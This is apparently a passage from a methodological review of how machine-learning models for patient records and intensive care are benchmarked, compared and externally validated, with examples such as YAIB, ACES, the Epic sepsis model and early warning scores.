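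Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) wrote in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* that researchers using the public databases still chose their tasks and preprocessing ad hoc, which made results hard to compare. They worked with clinicians to define tasks on HiRID, a high-resolution database from the university hospital in Bern, and published a pipeline that builds the data and the labels.

Each of these benchmarks still had its own cohort rules, so a difference between a MIMIC score and a HiRID score could come from the hospital or from the rules. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (YAIB; van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) applies one set of rules to several databases. It depends on *ricu* (Bennett, Plečko and colleagues, 2021), software that translates each hospital's codes into common variables. *ricu* loaded about 100 variables for 319,402 intensive care admissions from four American and European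 sources. One part of YAIB builds the cohorts and labels, and another trains and evaluates the models, so a researcher can change the cohort and keep the models fixed, or the reverse.

The YAIB researchers changed the exclusion rules on HiRID, changed the definition of sepsis, and compared several learners under each setting. They concluded that the choice of database, cohort definition and preprocessing had a major effect on performance, often larger than that of the model type. For example, researchers usually infer the onset of sepsis from signs of infection and organ failure, but in a database without reliable records of blood cultures, they have to infer infection from antibiotics alone. That changes which patients count as cases and when.

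Teams that use the same framework can still put unequal effort into improving their models. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) added pretraining to YAIB and used the framework's weighted loss to handle rare outcomes, but did not explore further ways to improve performance. Other teams can tune their models far more on the same cohorts.

### Cohort definitions as files

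The nine teams who tried to rebuild a diabetes cohort from the same paper failed because each had to interpret its written description. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) replaces such descriptions with a short file that a program executes. The first part of the file lists the events a task needs, such as admission, discharge and death, with the codes a particular database uses for them. The second part defines the cohort as time windows around those events and doesn't refer to any database, so a researcher moving the task to another hospital changes only the first part.

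Their example predicts death in hospital, with a hospital admission as the trigger. The model may use everything in the record up to 24 hours after admission, and the record up to that point must contain at least five events. The next window covers the first 48 hours after admission and must contain no discharge, death or new admission. The outcome is whichever comes first after that, discharge or death.

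This file excludes a patient who dies at hour 30, whoever runs it. This rule is probably where the rebuilt MIMIC cohorts went wrong. The example also leaves at least 24 hours between the last input and the earliest possible outcome, so a model can't score well by recognising patients in their final hours.

Xu and colleagues ran nine such files on part of MIMIC-IV, with 47,954 patients. A precise definition did not guarantee a usable cohort, since a task on heart function after an electrocardiogram yielded only 17 cases in 14 patients. The file for death in hospital with 48 hours of data produced 60,471 cases and the one with 24 hours produced 58,823, although fewer admissions last 48 hours. The two definitions presumably differ in something besides the number of hours. Readers can open the files to find out what, which they could not do with a written description.

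ACES does not yet read clinical notes, and someone still has to decide which codes count as, say, kidney failure in each hospital. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem to that decision, which takes less work than interpreting a whole methods section.

ACES works on records in the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), among other formats. MEDS stores a record as a long list of events, each with a patient, a time, a code and sometimes a value. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) calls it a lightweight schema and describes two tools built on it. MEDS-Tab turns the events into tables for learners such as gradient boosting, and MEDS-DEV lets researchers test models on many datasets, including private ones that they cannot share. With MEDS-DEV, teams exchange the task file and the model code, and the patient data stay where they are. Other toolkits also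 aim to make proper baselines easier to run. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026) describes a toolkit of the same name with more than 25 models and several dozen tasks.

### Twelve algorithms with equal attention

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, used MEDS to rebuild 12 algorithms first released between 2016 and 2025. To keep the effort roughly equal, they gave each algorithm to one AI coding agent, with the same template, tests and human review. The tests included checking that the rebuilt model could identify a single invented code that determined the outcome, and that it found no signal when the labels were shuffled.

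They trained every algorithm on two databases, MIMIC-IV and NWICU, which comes from a Chicago-area health system. Each database had ten clinically meaningful tasks and ten random ones. Each random task was to predict whether a chosen event code would occur within a chosen time span.

Gradient boosting on MEDS-Tab's largest feature set ranked first in all four settings. A pretrained transformer ranked second in three and third in the other. Logistic regression on MEDS-Tab's features was among the bottom three in every setting. This is close to a crossed comparison, and it shows an interaction between features and learner, since boosting did well with a very wide table of features and regression did badly. Gradient boosting had been available for nearly the whole decade, but earlier studies had usually given it a short, clinically chosen list of inputs. Pollet and McDermott count this as progress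 in features rather than architecture.

McDermott helped develop both MEDS and MEDS-Tab, so one of the winner's developers took part in the study. Giving every algorithm the same attention reduces this advantage but may not remove it. The researchers copied the other algorithms without consulting their developers, and say the copies may contain errors.

Rankings carried over well between settings. For any two of the four settings, 76% to 92% of the pairwise comparisons between algorithms agreed, and most of the disagreement was in the middle of the ranking. Within a setting, individual clinical tasks reversed the overall order of two algorithms in 15% to 17% of comparisons, and random tasks did so in 8% to 11%. Pollet and McDermott think that clinical tasks suit some algorithms better than others. Noise may explain part of the difference, because they required at least 40 patients in the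 smaller outcome group for clinical tasks and 150 for random tasks. An AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.08 with 40 cases and ±0.04 with 150.

They have other evidence that the pattern is partly real. The algorithms' rankings were more alike for the same clinical task in both databases than for unrelated tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.44). They also found a plausible reason for one such difference. One pretrained network had learned to predict the next event in a record, and another had learned to estimate the time until various events. The second did relatively better as the prediction horizon lengthened, and this trend was significant on NWICU but not on MIMIC-IV.

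### A paediatric benchmark on two cohorts

Most of these benchmarks cover adults. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard, 2026) covers children on antibiotics, with 5,515 patients from a public Chinese database and 2,059 from Zurich. Each morning, the models predict whether clinicians will change the treatment in the next 24 hours, for example by stopping it or switching to a narrower drug. The researchers mapped the data from both hospitals to the same 37 variables and assigned each child to only one of the training, validation and test sets.

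They compared "tabular" models, which receive a summary of the latest day, with sequence models, which also receive the previous days. AUROCs were similar, but for switching to a narrower drug in the Chinese cohort, the reported average F1 score was 0.33 for tabular models and 0.51 for sequence models.

That comparison is less even than it looks. The tabular average includes TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, whose decision threshold stayed at 0.5 while the other models had theirs tuned. The sequence average leaves out its own pretrained model, CLMBR, which did badly after training on adults. Without TabPFN, the tabular average is 0.37. The AUPRC, which needs no threshold, gives a different picture of TabPFN:

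| Outcome and cohort | LightGBM, latest day | TabPFN, latest day | Recurrent network (GRU), all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower drug, China | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.524 |
| Narrower drug, Zurich | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.433 |
| Antibiotics stopped, China | 0.097 | 0.278 | 0.093 |
| Antibiotics stopped, Zurich | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.128 |
| Short course, China | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.343 |
| Short course, Zurich | 0.374 | 0.412 | 0.411 |

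TabPFN matched or beat the recurrent network in most rows, although it did not receive data from the earlier days. Its score of 0.278 in the Chinese cohort had a standard deviation of 0.093 across runs. Raehse and colleagues still dropped it from their next experiment because it had "performed poorly". Testing the models on the same patients did not prevent this, because the decision depended on a threshold that had been tuned for one model but not another.

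The sequence models were also overconfident, while LightGBM's predicted risks were close to the observed frequencies for the more common outcomes. The researchers recommend LightGBM overall, and a recalibrated recurrent network where treatment changes are common and courses are long. The tabular models had no features summarising the earlier days, so the benchmark can't show whether the sequence models gained from their architecture or from the extra history.

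### Counts against a transformer and language models

The closest recent test of the claim that deep models have made feature engineering unnecessary is by Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*. They used EHRSHOT's fixed splits and compared three approaches:

- **Counts.** They grouped diagnosis and drug codes into 388 standard categories and counted each category in the last year and in all earlier years. This gave 776 features, which went to either LightGBM or TabPFN.
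- **A pretrained transformer.** CLMBR's summary of each patient went to the same two learners.
- **Language models.** One model read the record as text and wrote a short risk summary, and a smaller text model turned that summary into a prediction.

They tested eight outcomes. Since a patient can have several visits, they scored each patient once at the earliest labeled visit and, in a separate analysis, at the latest one. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each approach.

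| Outcome | Counts, earliest | CLMBR, earliest | Language models, earliest | Counts, latest | CLMBR, latest | Language models, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.793 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.784 | 0.872 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 | – | – | – |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.896 | 0.816 | 0.839 |
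| Hypertension | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.702 | 0.726 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.762 |
| High blood lipids | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.723 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.825 |

With the earliest labels, counts had the highest AUROC for five of the eight outcomes and the language models for three. With the latest labels, counts were best for four of the seven outcomes, the language models for two and CLMBR for one. Gao and colleagues left readmission out of the latest-label comparison because only 0.5% of patients had it. A low rate is expected because a patient's last recorded visit is rarely followed by another. The latest-label design also has a weakness: a hospital can't know which visit will be the last in a patient's record, so it could not make predictions at that point.

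The tally of wins could easily change. Counts and the language models were 0.0004 apart on transfer to intensive care, and the language models had a slightly higher average AUROC over the eight earliest-label outcomes (0.787 against 0.781). Most of that lead comes from lupus, which only about 100 of 3,864 patients developed. On lupus, the language models' AUROC was 0.133 higher, but their AUPRC was lower (0.093 against 0.118).

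Gao and colleagues also chose the better learner for each outcome by its score on the test patients, which favours approaches with more versions to choose from. If they had used either LightGBM or TabPFN for the counts throughout, counts and language models would have won four outcomes each with the earliest labels. Using TabPFN throughout would also have cut the counts' wins with the latest labels from four to two. CLMBR, a transformer, had the same choice of learners and still lost to counts on seven of eight outcomes with the earliest labels, so the counts' advantage over CLMBR is more robust than their advantage over the language models.

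Grouping the codes mattered as much as the choice of approach. It raised LightGBM's AUROC by 0.018 to 0.029 over counts of the ungrouped codes on every outcome with the earliest labels. Without grouping, even the better count model would have won on only two of the eight outcomes. A paper that used ungrouped counts as its baseline could have reported, on the same patients, that language models clearly beat counts.

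The comparison was unequal in other ways too. All inputs came from diagnoses and drugs, although CLMBR's developers had designed it to read procedures and test codes as well. The language models had 8 and 14 billion parameters, date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The team had also worked on both approaches that did well, and CLMBR was the only competitor from elsewhere. Gao co-authored the competition report that the researchers cite in support of grouped codes, and had earlier proposed a version of the language-model pipeline. The data come from a single institution. The researchers also scored each patient once, so their results cannot be compared with those on EHRSHOT's public leaderboard, which uses the same split but counts every labelled visit.

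### Competitions

A competition gives every team the same task, lets teams engineer their own features, and offers a prize for doing well. That makes it a better test of complete systems than a benchmark in which one team runs all the baselines.

PhysioNet's 2012 challenge used three sets of intensive care stays. Teams received outcomes for the first set, got feedback on the second and were ranked on the third, which the organisers kept hidden. The score was the lower of sensitivity and precision for predicting death in hospital. The winning tree ensemble scored 0.535, compared with 0.313 for SAPS-I, an older severity score.

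In the 2019 challenge, teams built models to predict sepsis several hours before its onset. Reyna and colleagues, who organised it, collected data on more than 60,000 patients from three hospital systems and released training data from only two. Models earned points for early warnings and lost points for late or false ones. A model that never raised an alarm scored 0 and a perfect one scored 1. The challenge received 853 submissions from 104 teams. The winners, Morrill and colleagues, used gradient boosting with "signature" features, which describe the order and shape of changes in several measurements at once. Their model scored about 0.43 on new patients from each of the two training systems but about −0.12 on the third, which is worse than never raising an alarm. Testing only on patients from the training systems would not have revealed this drop.

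To protect patient privacy, teams in the EHR DREAM mortality challenge sent their programs to the University of Washington, where the programs were trained on the records of more than 1.1 million patients without the teams seeing the data. Bergquist and colleagues (2023) then evaluated 25 models on patients whose data the health system collected afterwards. The best model had an AUROC of 0.947 and an AUPRC of 0.487. The high AUROC partly reflects the wide range of risk among a health system's patients, from healthy people to those who are dying. The models also differed in accuracy between groups defined by race or gender, even though all were trained on the same data.

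Engineered features did well in all three competitions. Gao and colleagues took their grouped counts from this tradition, citing the DREAM challenge for both the grouping and the strength of LightGBM. However, the 2012 and 2019 competitions predate today's large pretrained models for health records, and neither supplied the millions of unlabelled records that such models learn from.

### Leakage in a shared benchmark

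Leakage can occur when organisers randomly assign stays to the training and test sets, because a patient with several stays can appear in both. In the Zurich cohort, 2,059 children had 2,789 admissions, so at least 730 admissions belonged to a child who appears more than once. In the Chinese cohort the figure is only 156. The risk would have been greater if Raehse and colleagues had split individual days at random, because a child's records from consecutive days are very similar. Keeping all of a patient's data in one set prevents both problems.

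Preprocessing can also leak information from the test patients. A team that selects features by their association with the outcome in all patients, including the test patients, has already used the test labels. Filling in missing values with an average computed from all patients is usually a much smaller problem, but both are avoided by estimating every preprocessing step from the training patients alone.

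A third kind of leakage comes from inputs recorded after the prediction time or closely tied to the outcome. MIMIC's diagnosis codes are a familiar example. Antibiotics are another, if researchers use the first dose to decide when sepsis began and also give the model the drug record. Pretrained models can also leak information if their pretraining data include the test patients. A benchmark's published split prevents this only if whoever pretrained the model excluded those patients.

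A leak in a shared pipeline doesn't affect all models equally, even though they all use the same flawed data. If a code in the record gives away the outcome, a network that takes every code as input can exploit it, but a regression on 17 vital signs can't. The leak then looks like an advantage of rich inputs and flexible models.

### Using one test set many times

Each team that chooses between models by their test scores uses up some of the test set's value, even if no single team cheats. Suppose 100 equally good models each have an AUROC with a standard error of 0.01, and the correlation between any two scores is 0.8. Most of the error is then common to all of them. The part that differs between models has a standard deviation of

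0.01 × √(1 − 0.8) = 0.0045.

As with 100 tuning trials, the best of 100 draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model on the leaderboard would lead the typical one by 0.011 through luck alone. Its expected lead on new patients would be zero. A paired test against one baseline does not correct for this, because it assumes the winner was the only model tried. A correction for the number of attempts would help, but nobody knows how many unpublished attempts teams made on MIMIC-III.

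Models differ in quality, so a large lead is unlikely to come from selection alone. Pollet and McDermott found that the top and bottom of their ranking stayed in place across two databases, which supports this. Their finding gives little reason to trust a new model's lead of 0.005 on a test set that researchers have used for seven years.

Hidden labels and a limit on submissions slow overfitting to the shared test set, and a final test on patients whose data were collected after the deadline, as in the DREAM challenge, avoids it. Random tasks are an easier but partial remedy. Anyone can draw a new medical code and time span to create a prediction task that no team has tuned for, although the patients remain the same.

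Many of these benchmarks, including those on MIMIC, HiRID and EHRSHOT, also draw all their patients from one institution. A random split puts the same hospital's coding habits, equipment and treatment routines into the training and test sets, so a model can depend on them without scoring lower on the test. Raehse and colleagues had real dates for their Zurich patients, so they could check one version of this problem by testing on later patients. Scores were consistently lower than on randomly chosen patients.

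## Testing models at other hospitals and in later years

External validation measures how a model performs at other hospitals, which a benchmark built from one hospital's records cannot do. Suppose the team in the invented comparison tests its compact network from cohort A at a third hospital, C, and the AUROC falls from 0.860 to 0.820. The team now knows how well the network ranks hospital C's patients, but not whether the network is better than gradient boosting on engineered features, because nobody has run the boosting model there.

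For a fair comparison, the team would run both models on the same patients at C, a hospital whose patients neither model's developers used. Running the old boosting model on the held-out patients of cohort A instead would favor the network, because the network's developers fitted it to patients from the same hospital, while the boosting model was developed elsewhere. Even a fair test at C would only rank the two complete systems, without explaining why one scores higher.

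### One model in many hospitals

De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight published models on 46,914 hospital patients from 18 countries. They divided the data into 27 clusters, each a hospital, a study cohort or a country. One model uses only age, history of high blood pressure and history of heart disease. Its average AUROC over 24 clusters was 0.77, compared with 0.88 on the patients its developers fitted it to.

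The 95% confidence interval for that average was 0.73 to 0.80. The 95% prediction interval, the range expected in a new cluster, was 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital considering the model needs the prediction interval, because the model's performance there may differ from the average.

Calibration varied even more. On average, 35% fewer patients died than the model predicted. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so in a new hospital the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

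Scores vary between sites for older diseases too, not only for Covid-19, which was new and whose treatment changed quickly. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, used data from 14 studies of subarachnoid haemorrhage, in which an aneurysm bursts and bleeds around the brain. Their model predicts whether a patient will recover well from six predictors, including age, aneurysm size and the patient's condition on admission. They fitted it 14 times, each time leaving out one study and testing the model on that study's patients.

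The AUROC ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.84. The calibration slope ranged from 0.10 to 1.31, although the paper's summary gives the lower end as 0.53. A researcher with only one of the 14 studies could have judged the same model useless or excellent, depending on the study.

The model's AUROC of 0.52 came from wrong predicted risks, although De Winkel and colleagues attribute it to case mix. By their own figures, correct risks would have given 0.78 on the same patients, so the patients were varied enough for a higher score. Case mix does explain the model's low AUROC of 0.71 in a trial that admitted only patients in fairly good condition, where correct risks would have given only 0.68.

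### Why one external test settles little

Another of the eight covid-19 models uses age, oxygen saturation and two blood tests. Its developers reported an AUROC of 0.89 on their development patients and 0.98 on an external validation set. De Jong and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.75 across nine clusters, so the external validation result was far too optimistic.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever finally validated, because patients differ between places and over time, as do the ways staff measure predictors and outcomes. An external test therefore shows how a model performs in one setting during one period. Even good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee good results at the next one, or at the same hospitals five years later.

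Their examples of change over time concern calibration more than ranking. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 without a steady decline. Over the same period, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

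Changing the type of model does not prevent this drift. In a study of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, researchers fitted logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and other models to admissions from 2003, then tested them on later patients up to 2012. Every model increasingly overestimated the risk, but the AUROCs stayed near 0.75, so comparing the models by AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

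Some journals require papers that present a new model to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues question this rule because it may encourage developers to report results from one favourable setting. They also object that the criteria used to declare success, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, have no scientific basis.

The objection applies more to calling a model "validated" than to testing it at another hospital. A bad result at one outside hospital is a good reason for caution everywhere, but a good result is reassuring only for hospitals much like that one. It would be more useful to require results from several sites, including how much they vary and the calibration at each. Van Calster and colleagues also advise hospitals to test a model on their own patients before installing it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. They cite a rule of thumb that such a test needs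 at least 100 to 200 patients with the less common outcome.

### The Epic sepsis model

A developer's score and an outside score can both be correct and still differ if they refer to different outcomes or prediction times. A well-studied example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a health record software company, which released the first version in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes an outside test by Wong and colleagues, published in 2021, which found an AUROC of 0.63, well below earlier reports. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside studies of the first version.

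Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the gap arose partly because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor and its developers had checked it against outcome labels that were not clinical. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. If the evaluator counts sepsis from a later moment, a model that raises its score after the order will look accurate without giving the doctor new information.

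Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, where it scored every patient every 15 minutes. They calculated the AUROC in several ways:

| What the AUROC measures | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
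|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result per encounter, scores before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| One result per encounter, scores before staff ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Every score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Every score, sepsis at any later time in the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Epic's range is consistent with the top row and lies at or above every value in the bottom row. Whether the evaluation supports Epic's figure therefore depends on how the evaluator counts, and readers can't tell the method from the AUROC alone. The method can also change how the sites rank, since Emory scored higher than Oregon in the top row but lower in the bottom row.

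The sites also differ within each row. The median encounter lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth and about a day at the other two sites. Many of the short encounters were probably emergency visits by patients who soon went home and were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Most sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth also began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues think the model detects such cases more easily than sepsis that begins later in the stay.

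The same score was not equivalent across sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory needed 37. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters had sepsis. The AUROCs also leave out some of the patients who most need a warning. The model has no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a reliable score was available. At Michigan, that removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

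Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same encounters, where its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version did better at every site. This is a fair comparison of the two systems and supports upgrading, but it is weak evidence about whether boosting outperforms regression, because Epic changed more than the learning algorithm. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version has fixed coefficients, while the second is trained locally on the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues used the same definition to count cases, which favoured the second version, much as the choice of outcome favoured some of the cardiovascular scores that Siontis and colleagues reviewed.

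### Several models on the same new patients

Independent researchers can test many published models on patients whom none of the developers had used, so that no model has the advantage of being tested on its own developers' data. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) did this early in the covid-19 pandemic in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*. They rebuilt 22 models from the papers that described them and ran them on 411 adults admitted to a London hospital between February and April 2020. They also tested five single predictors that they had chosen in advance.

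The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. Oxygen saturation on admission predicted deterioration (death or the start of breathing support) with an AUROC of 0.76, and age predicted death with the same AUROC. One of the two models that reached 0.78 was NEWS2, a bedside points score that predates the pandemic. With 411 patients, each of these AUROCs has a margin of error of about ±0.05, so the best models could still be slightly better than oxygen saturation or age alone.

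Nine of the 22 models gave probabilities that the researchers could check. Their calibration slopes ranged from 0.18 to 1.04, and six were 0.53 or lower, so most of these models predicted risks that were much too extreme.

Gupta and colleagues also measured net benefit, which combines ranking and calibration into one number for a decision. It is

net benefit = sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × w,

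where π is the share of patients with the outcome and w is the odds at the risk above which staff would treat. If staff treat everyone with a risk above 20%, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, meaning that one missed case is as bad as four unnecessary treatments. In the London cohort, 28% of patients died, so treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.28 − 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.10. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60 would reach 0.15.

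No model had a consistently higher net benefit than the best single predictor across the thresholds. The researchers first recalibrated every model and predictor to the London patients, so the models' poor calibration does not explain this result. The best single predictor is a demanding baseline that takes almost no work to run, and a developer could include it in any paper. But the study covers one hospital in one wave of the pandemic, and a model with more predictors might do better elsewhere.

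Engineered features did much better in a comparison of early warning scores. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) tested six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. The outcome was death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Three of the scores (eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index) are commercial. The other three (NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS) are points systems that staff can calculate by hand.

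| Score | AUROC, all campuses | Lowest and highest campus | Correct alerts at matched sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 0.866 to 0.931 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 0.780 to 0.874 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 0.784 to 0.870 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 0.746 to 0.881 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 0.727 to 0.856 | 6.3% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 0.720 to 0.806 | 8.2% |

The last column uses alert thresholds chosen so that each score's sensitivity matches that of a NEWS of 5, about 51%. MEWS has too few levels to match this closely, and its sensitivity was only 44%, which makes its figure look better than it should.

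eCART uses gradient boosting and dozens of inputs, including trends and the extreme values of the previous 24 hours. Edelson and colleagues credit both the learner and the inputs, and the test cannot separate them. A simple points score still beat the Epic index at all seven campuses, so a proprietary algorithm is not automatically a strong baseline.

Testing both scores on the same patients mattered here. The Epic index scored 0.856 at its best campus, and NEWS scored 0.784 at its worst. If two separate papers had each reported one of those results, the Epic index would have appeared better by 0.072, although NEWS scored higher at both campuses.

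Contrary to this ranking, the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two of three earlier outside studies. The three studies defined deterioration differently, and one counted calls to a rapid response team as deterioration. Staff could see the Epic score when they decided whether to call, which may have favoured it.

eCART's win also needs independent confirmation. Four of the researchers were also among the authors of eCART's development paper, by Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. One of the affiliations in the comparison is AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for the score. A lead of 0.064 that holds at every campus is hard to explain by that alone.

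### Deep and conventional models across eleven databases

John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, ran the most direct external test of deep models against simpler ones. They compared a transformer and a ResNet (a deep network with shortcut connections between layers) with logistic regression and gradient boosting (XGBoost). The models predicted dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder from age, sex, a score for other illnesses, and yes-or-no indicators for diagnoses and drugs in the previous year. The researchers developed the models on up to six databases from the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, then tested each model on the other ten of eleven databases.

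Each figure in the table is a model's mean AUROC for dementia over the ten databases that did not supply its development data. The individual AUROCs come from John and colleagues' poster.

| Development database | Dementia cases | Logistic regression | XGBoost | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optum EHR, US | 306,923 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Clinformatics, US | 136,018 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
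| General practices, Netherlands | 3,094 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Columbia, US | 2,499 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Stanford, US | 2,209 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Ajou hospital, South Korea | 587 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

With more than 100,000 cases, the models perform about equally well. With a few thousand, the two conventional models perform better, and with 587 the transformer does little better than chance. Across all three diseases, the conventional models ranked significantly higher in the external tests, and the researchers conclude that conventional models transfer better to new databases.

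That conclusion goes a little too far, because the gap was already present in internal validation. On held-out patients from the Korean hospital, logistic regression scored 0.78 for dementia and the transformer 0.63. John and colleagues found no significant difference between the learners in internal validation, but they had at most 16 sets of internal scores, compared with up to 160 external ones, so the internal test could detect only large differences. The deep models seem mainly to have needed more data, and their lower performance carried over to the other databases.

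External testing showed that one result was misleading. The transformer developed on the Korean hospital's 41 lung cancer cases scored 0.85 at that hospital and between 0.47 and 0.63 everywhere else.

The conventional models led even though the researchers tried 100 random settings for each deep model and a grid of only 18 for XGBoost. The inputs may explain some of the lead, because flattening a year of records into yes-or-no indicators removes the order of events, which a transformer can use. The researchers also did not pretrain any of the networks. They recommend conventional models for this kind of data, but they expect sequences, measurements and pretraining to help deep models more.

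Calibration got worse outside the development database for all four learners, and ResNet was the worst calibrated. Among models with an AUROC of at least 0.70, the learners did not differ significantly in calibration. For dementia, the patients mattered more than the learner, and every model did badly on a database of American employees and their families, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.68. That database only covers people up to age 65, so age, the strongest predictor, varies much less there.

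### Moving a feature set to another hospital

A model can run only at hospitals that record its predictors. None of the datasets that de Jong and colleagues collected contained the predictors of all eight models. The model with three predictors ran in 24 clusters, while a version by the same developers with eight predictors, including several laboratory tests, ran in three. *A study protocol of external validation of eight COVID-19 prognostic models* describes a similar planned study in older patients, which had to leave out five of 15 eligible models because its cohorts lacked some of the predictors.

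Missing predictors can make a comparison unfair even within one study, because they can limit where each model is tested. Among the covid-19 models that De Jong and colleagues compared, the 4C Mortality Score, which takes eight inputs, had the highest average AUROC, 0.80. But that average came from six clusters, while a three-predictor model's average of 0.77 came from 24. De Jong and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate each model's AUROC in each country, and the 4C score still ranked first. The method assumes that a model's lead is the same in every country, which can't be checked in countries where the model was not run.

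Hospitals can also record a variable for only some patients. In the London cohort, 45% of patients had a result for lactate dehydrogenase, a marker of tissue damage, and 37% had one for D-dimer, a marker of clotting. Gupta and colleagues replaced the missing results with statistically plausible values. A model that depends on such a test may rank patients less accurately because many of the test values are estimates. This is a real disadvantage for a hospital that seldom orders the test, but it does not show that the test has no predictive value.

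The haemorrhage studies show a similar pattern. Three of the 14 did not record where the aneurysm was, and in all three the model's AUROC was lower than it would have been if its predicted risks had been correct. One of them was the study with the AUROC of 0.52. Missing data cannot fully explain that score, because the study recorded age and condition on admission for every patient.

Two hospitals may record the same variable but define it differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe 2,407 women with ovarian tumours whom 40 clinicians examined. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from 0% to about 20% between clinicians, who disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model can also perform worse when a new hospital measures a predictor more precisely than the original one did. Random error in a predictor weakens its apparent effect, so a coefficient fitted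 to imprecise measurements is too small for precise ones.

Features computed from the raw record reflect local recording practices. The 714 features of the MIMIC-III benchmark include the number of measurements in each time window, which depends on how often nurses take readings as well as on how ill the patient is. A network that receives flags for missing values can learn the same practices. Raw database codes are the least portable input. A model that used only the Boston hospital's old code for heart rate would have received no heart rate data after the hospital changed record systems in 2008.

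Mapping every database to a common vocabulary makes external testing easier. John and colleagues could run one set of models in eleven databases because all of them used the same standard format. They still list incomplete records and different coding practices among the likely reasons for poor external scores.

### Recalibrating and refitting locally

A hospital can adapt an outside model without rebuilding it. The lightest method, recalibration, keeps all the model's weights and fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients:

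new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

If b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it can correct the predicted risks but cannot raise the AUROC. For EuroSCORE in 2011, setting b to 1 and a to about −1 would have corrected most of the overestimate. At the other extreme, the hospital can discard the outside model and fit a new one to its own patients.

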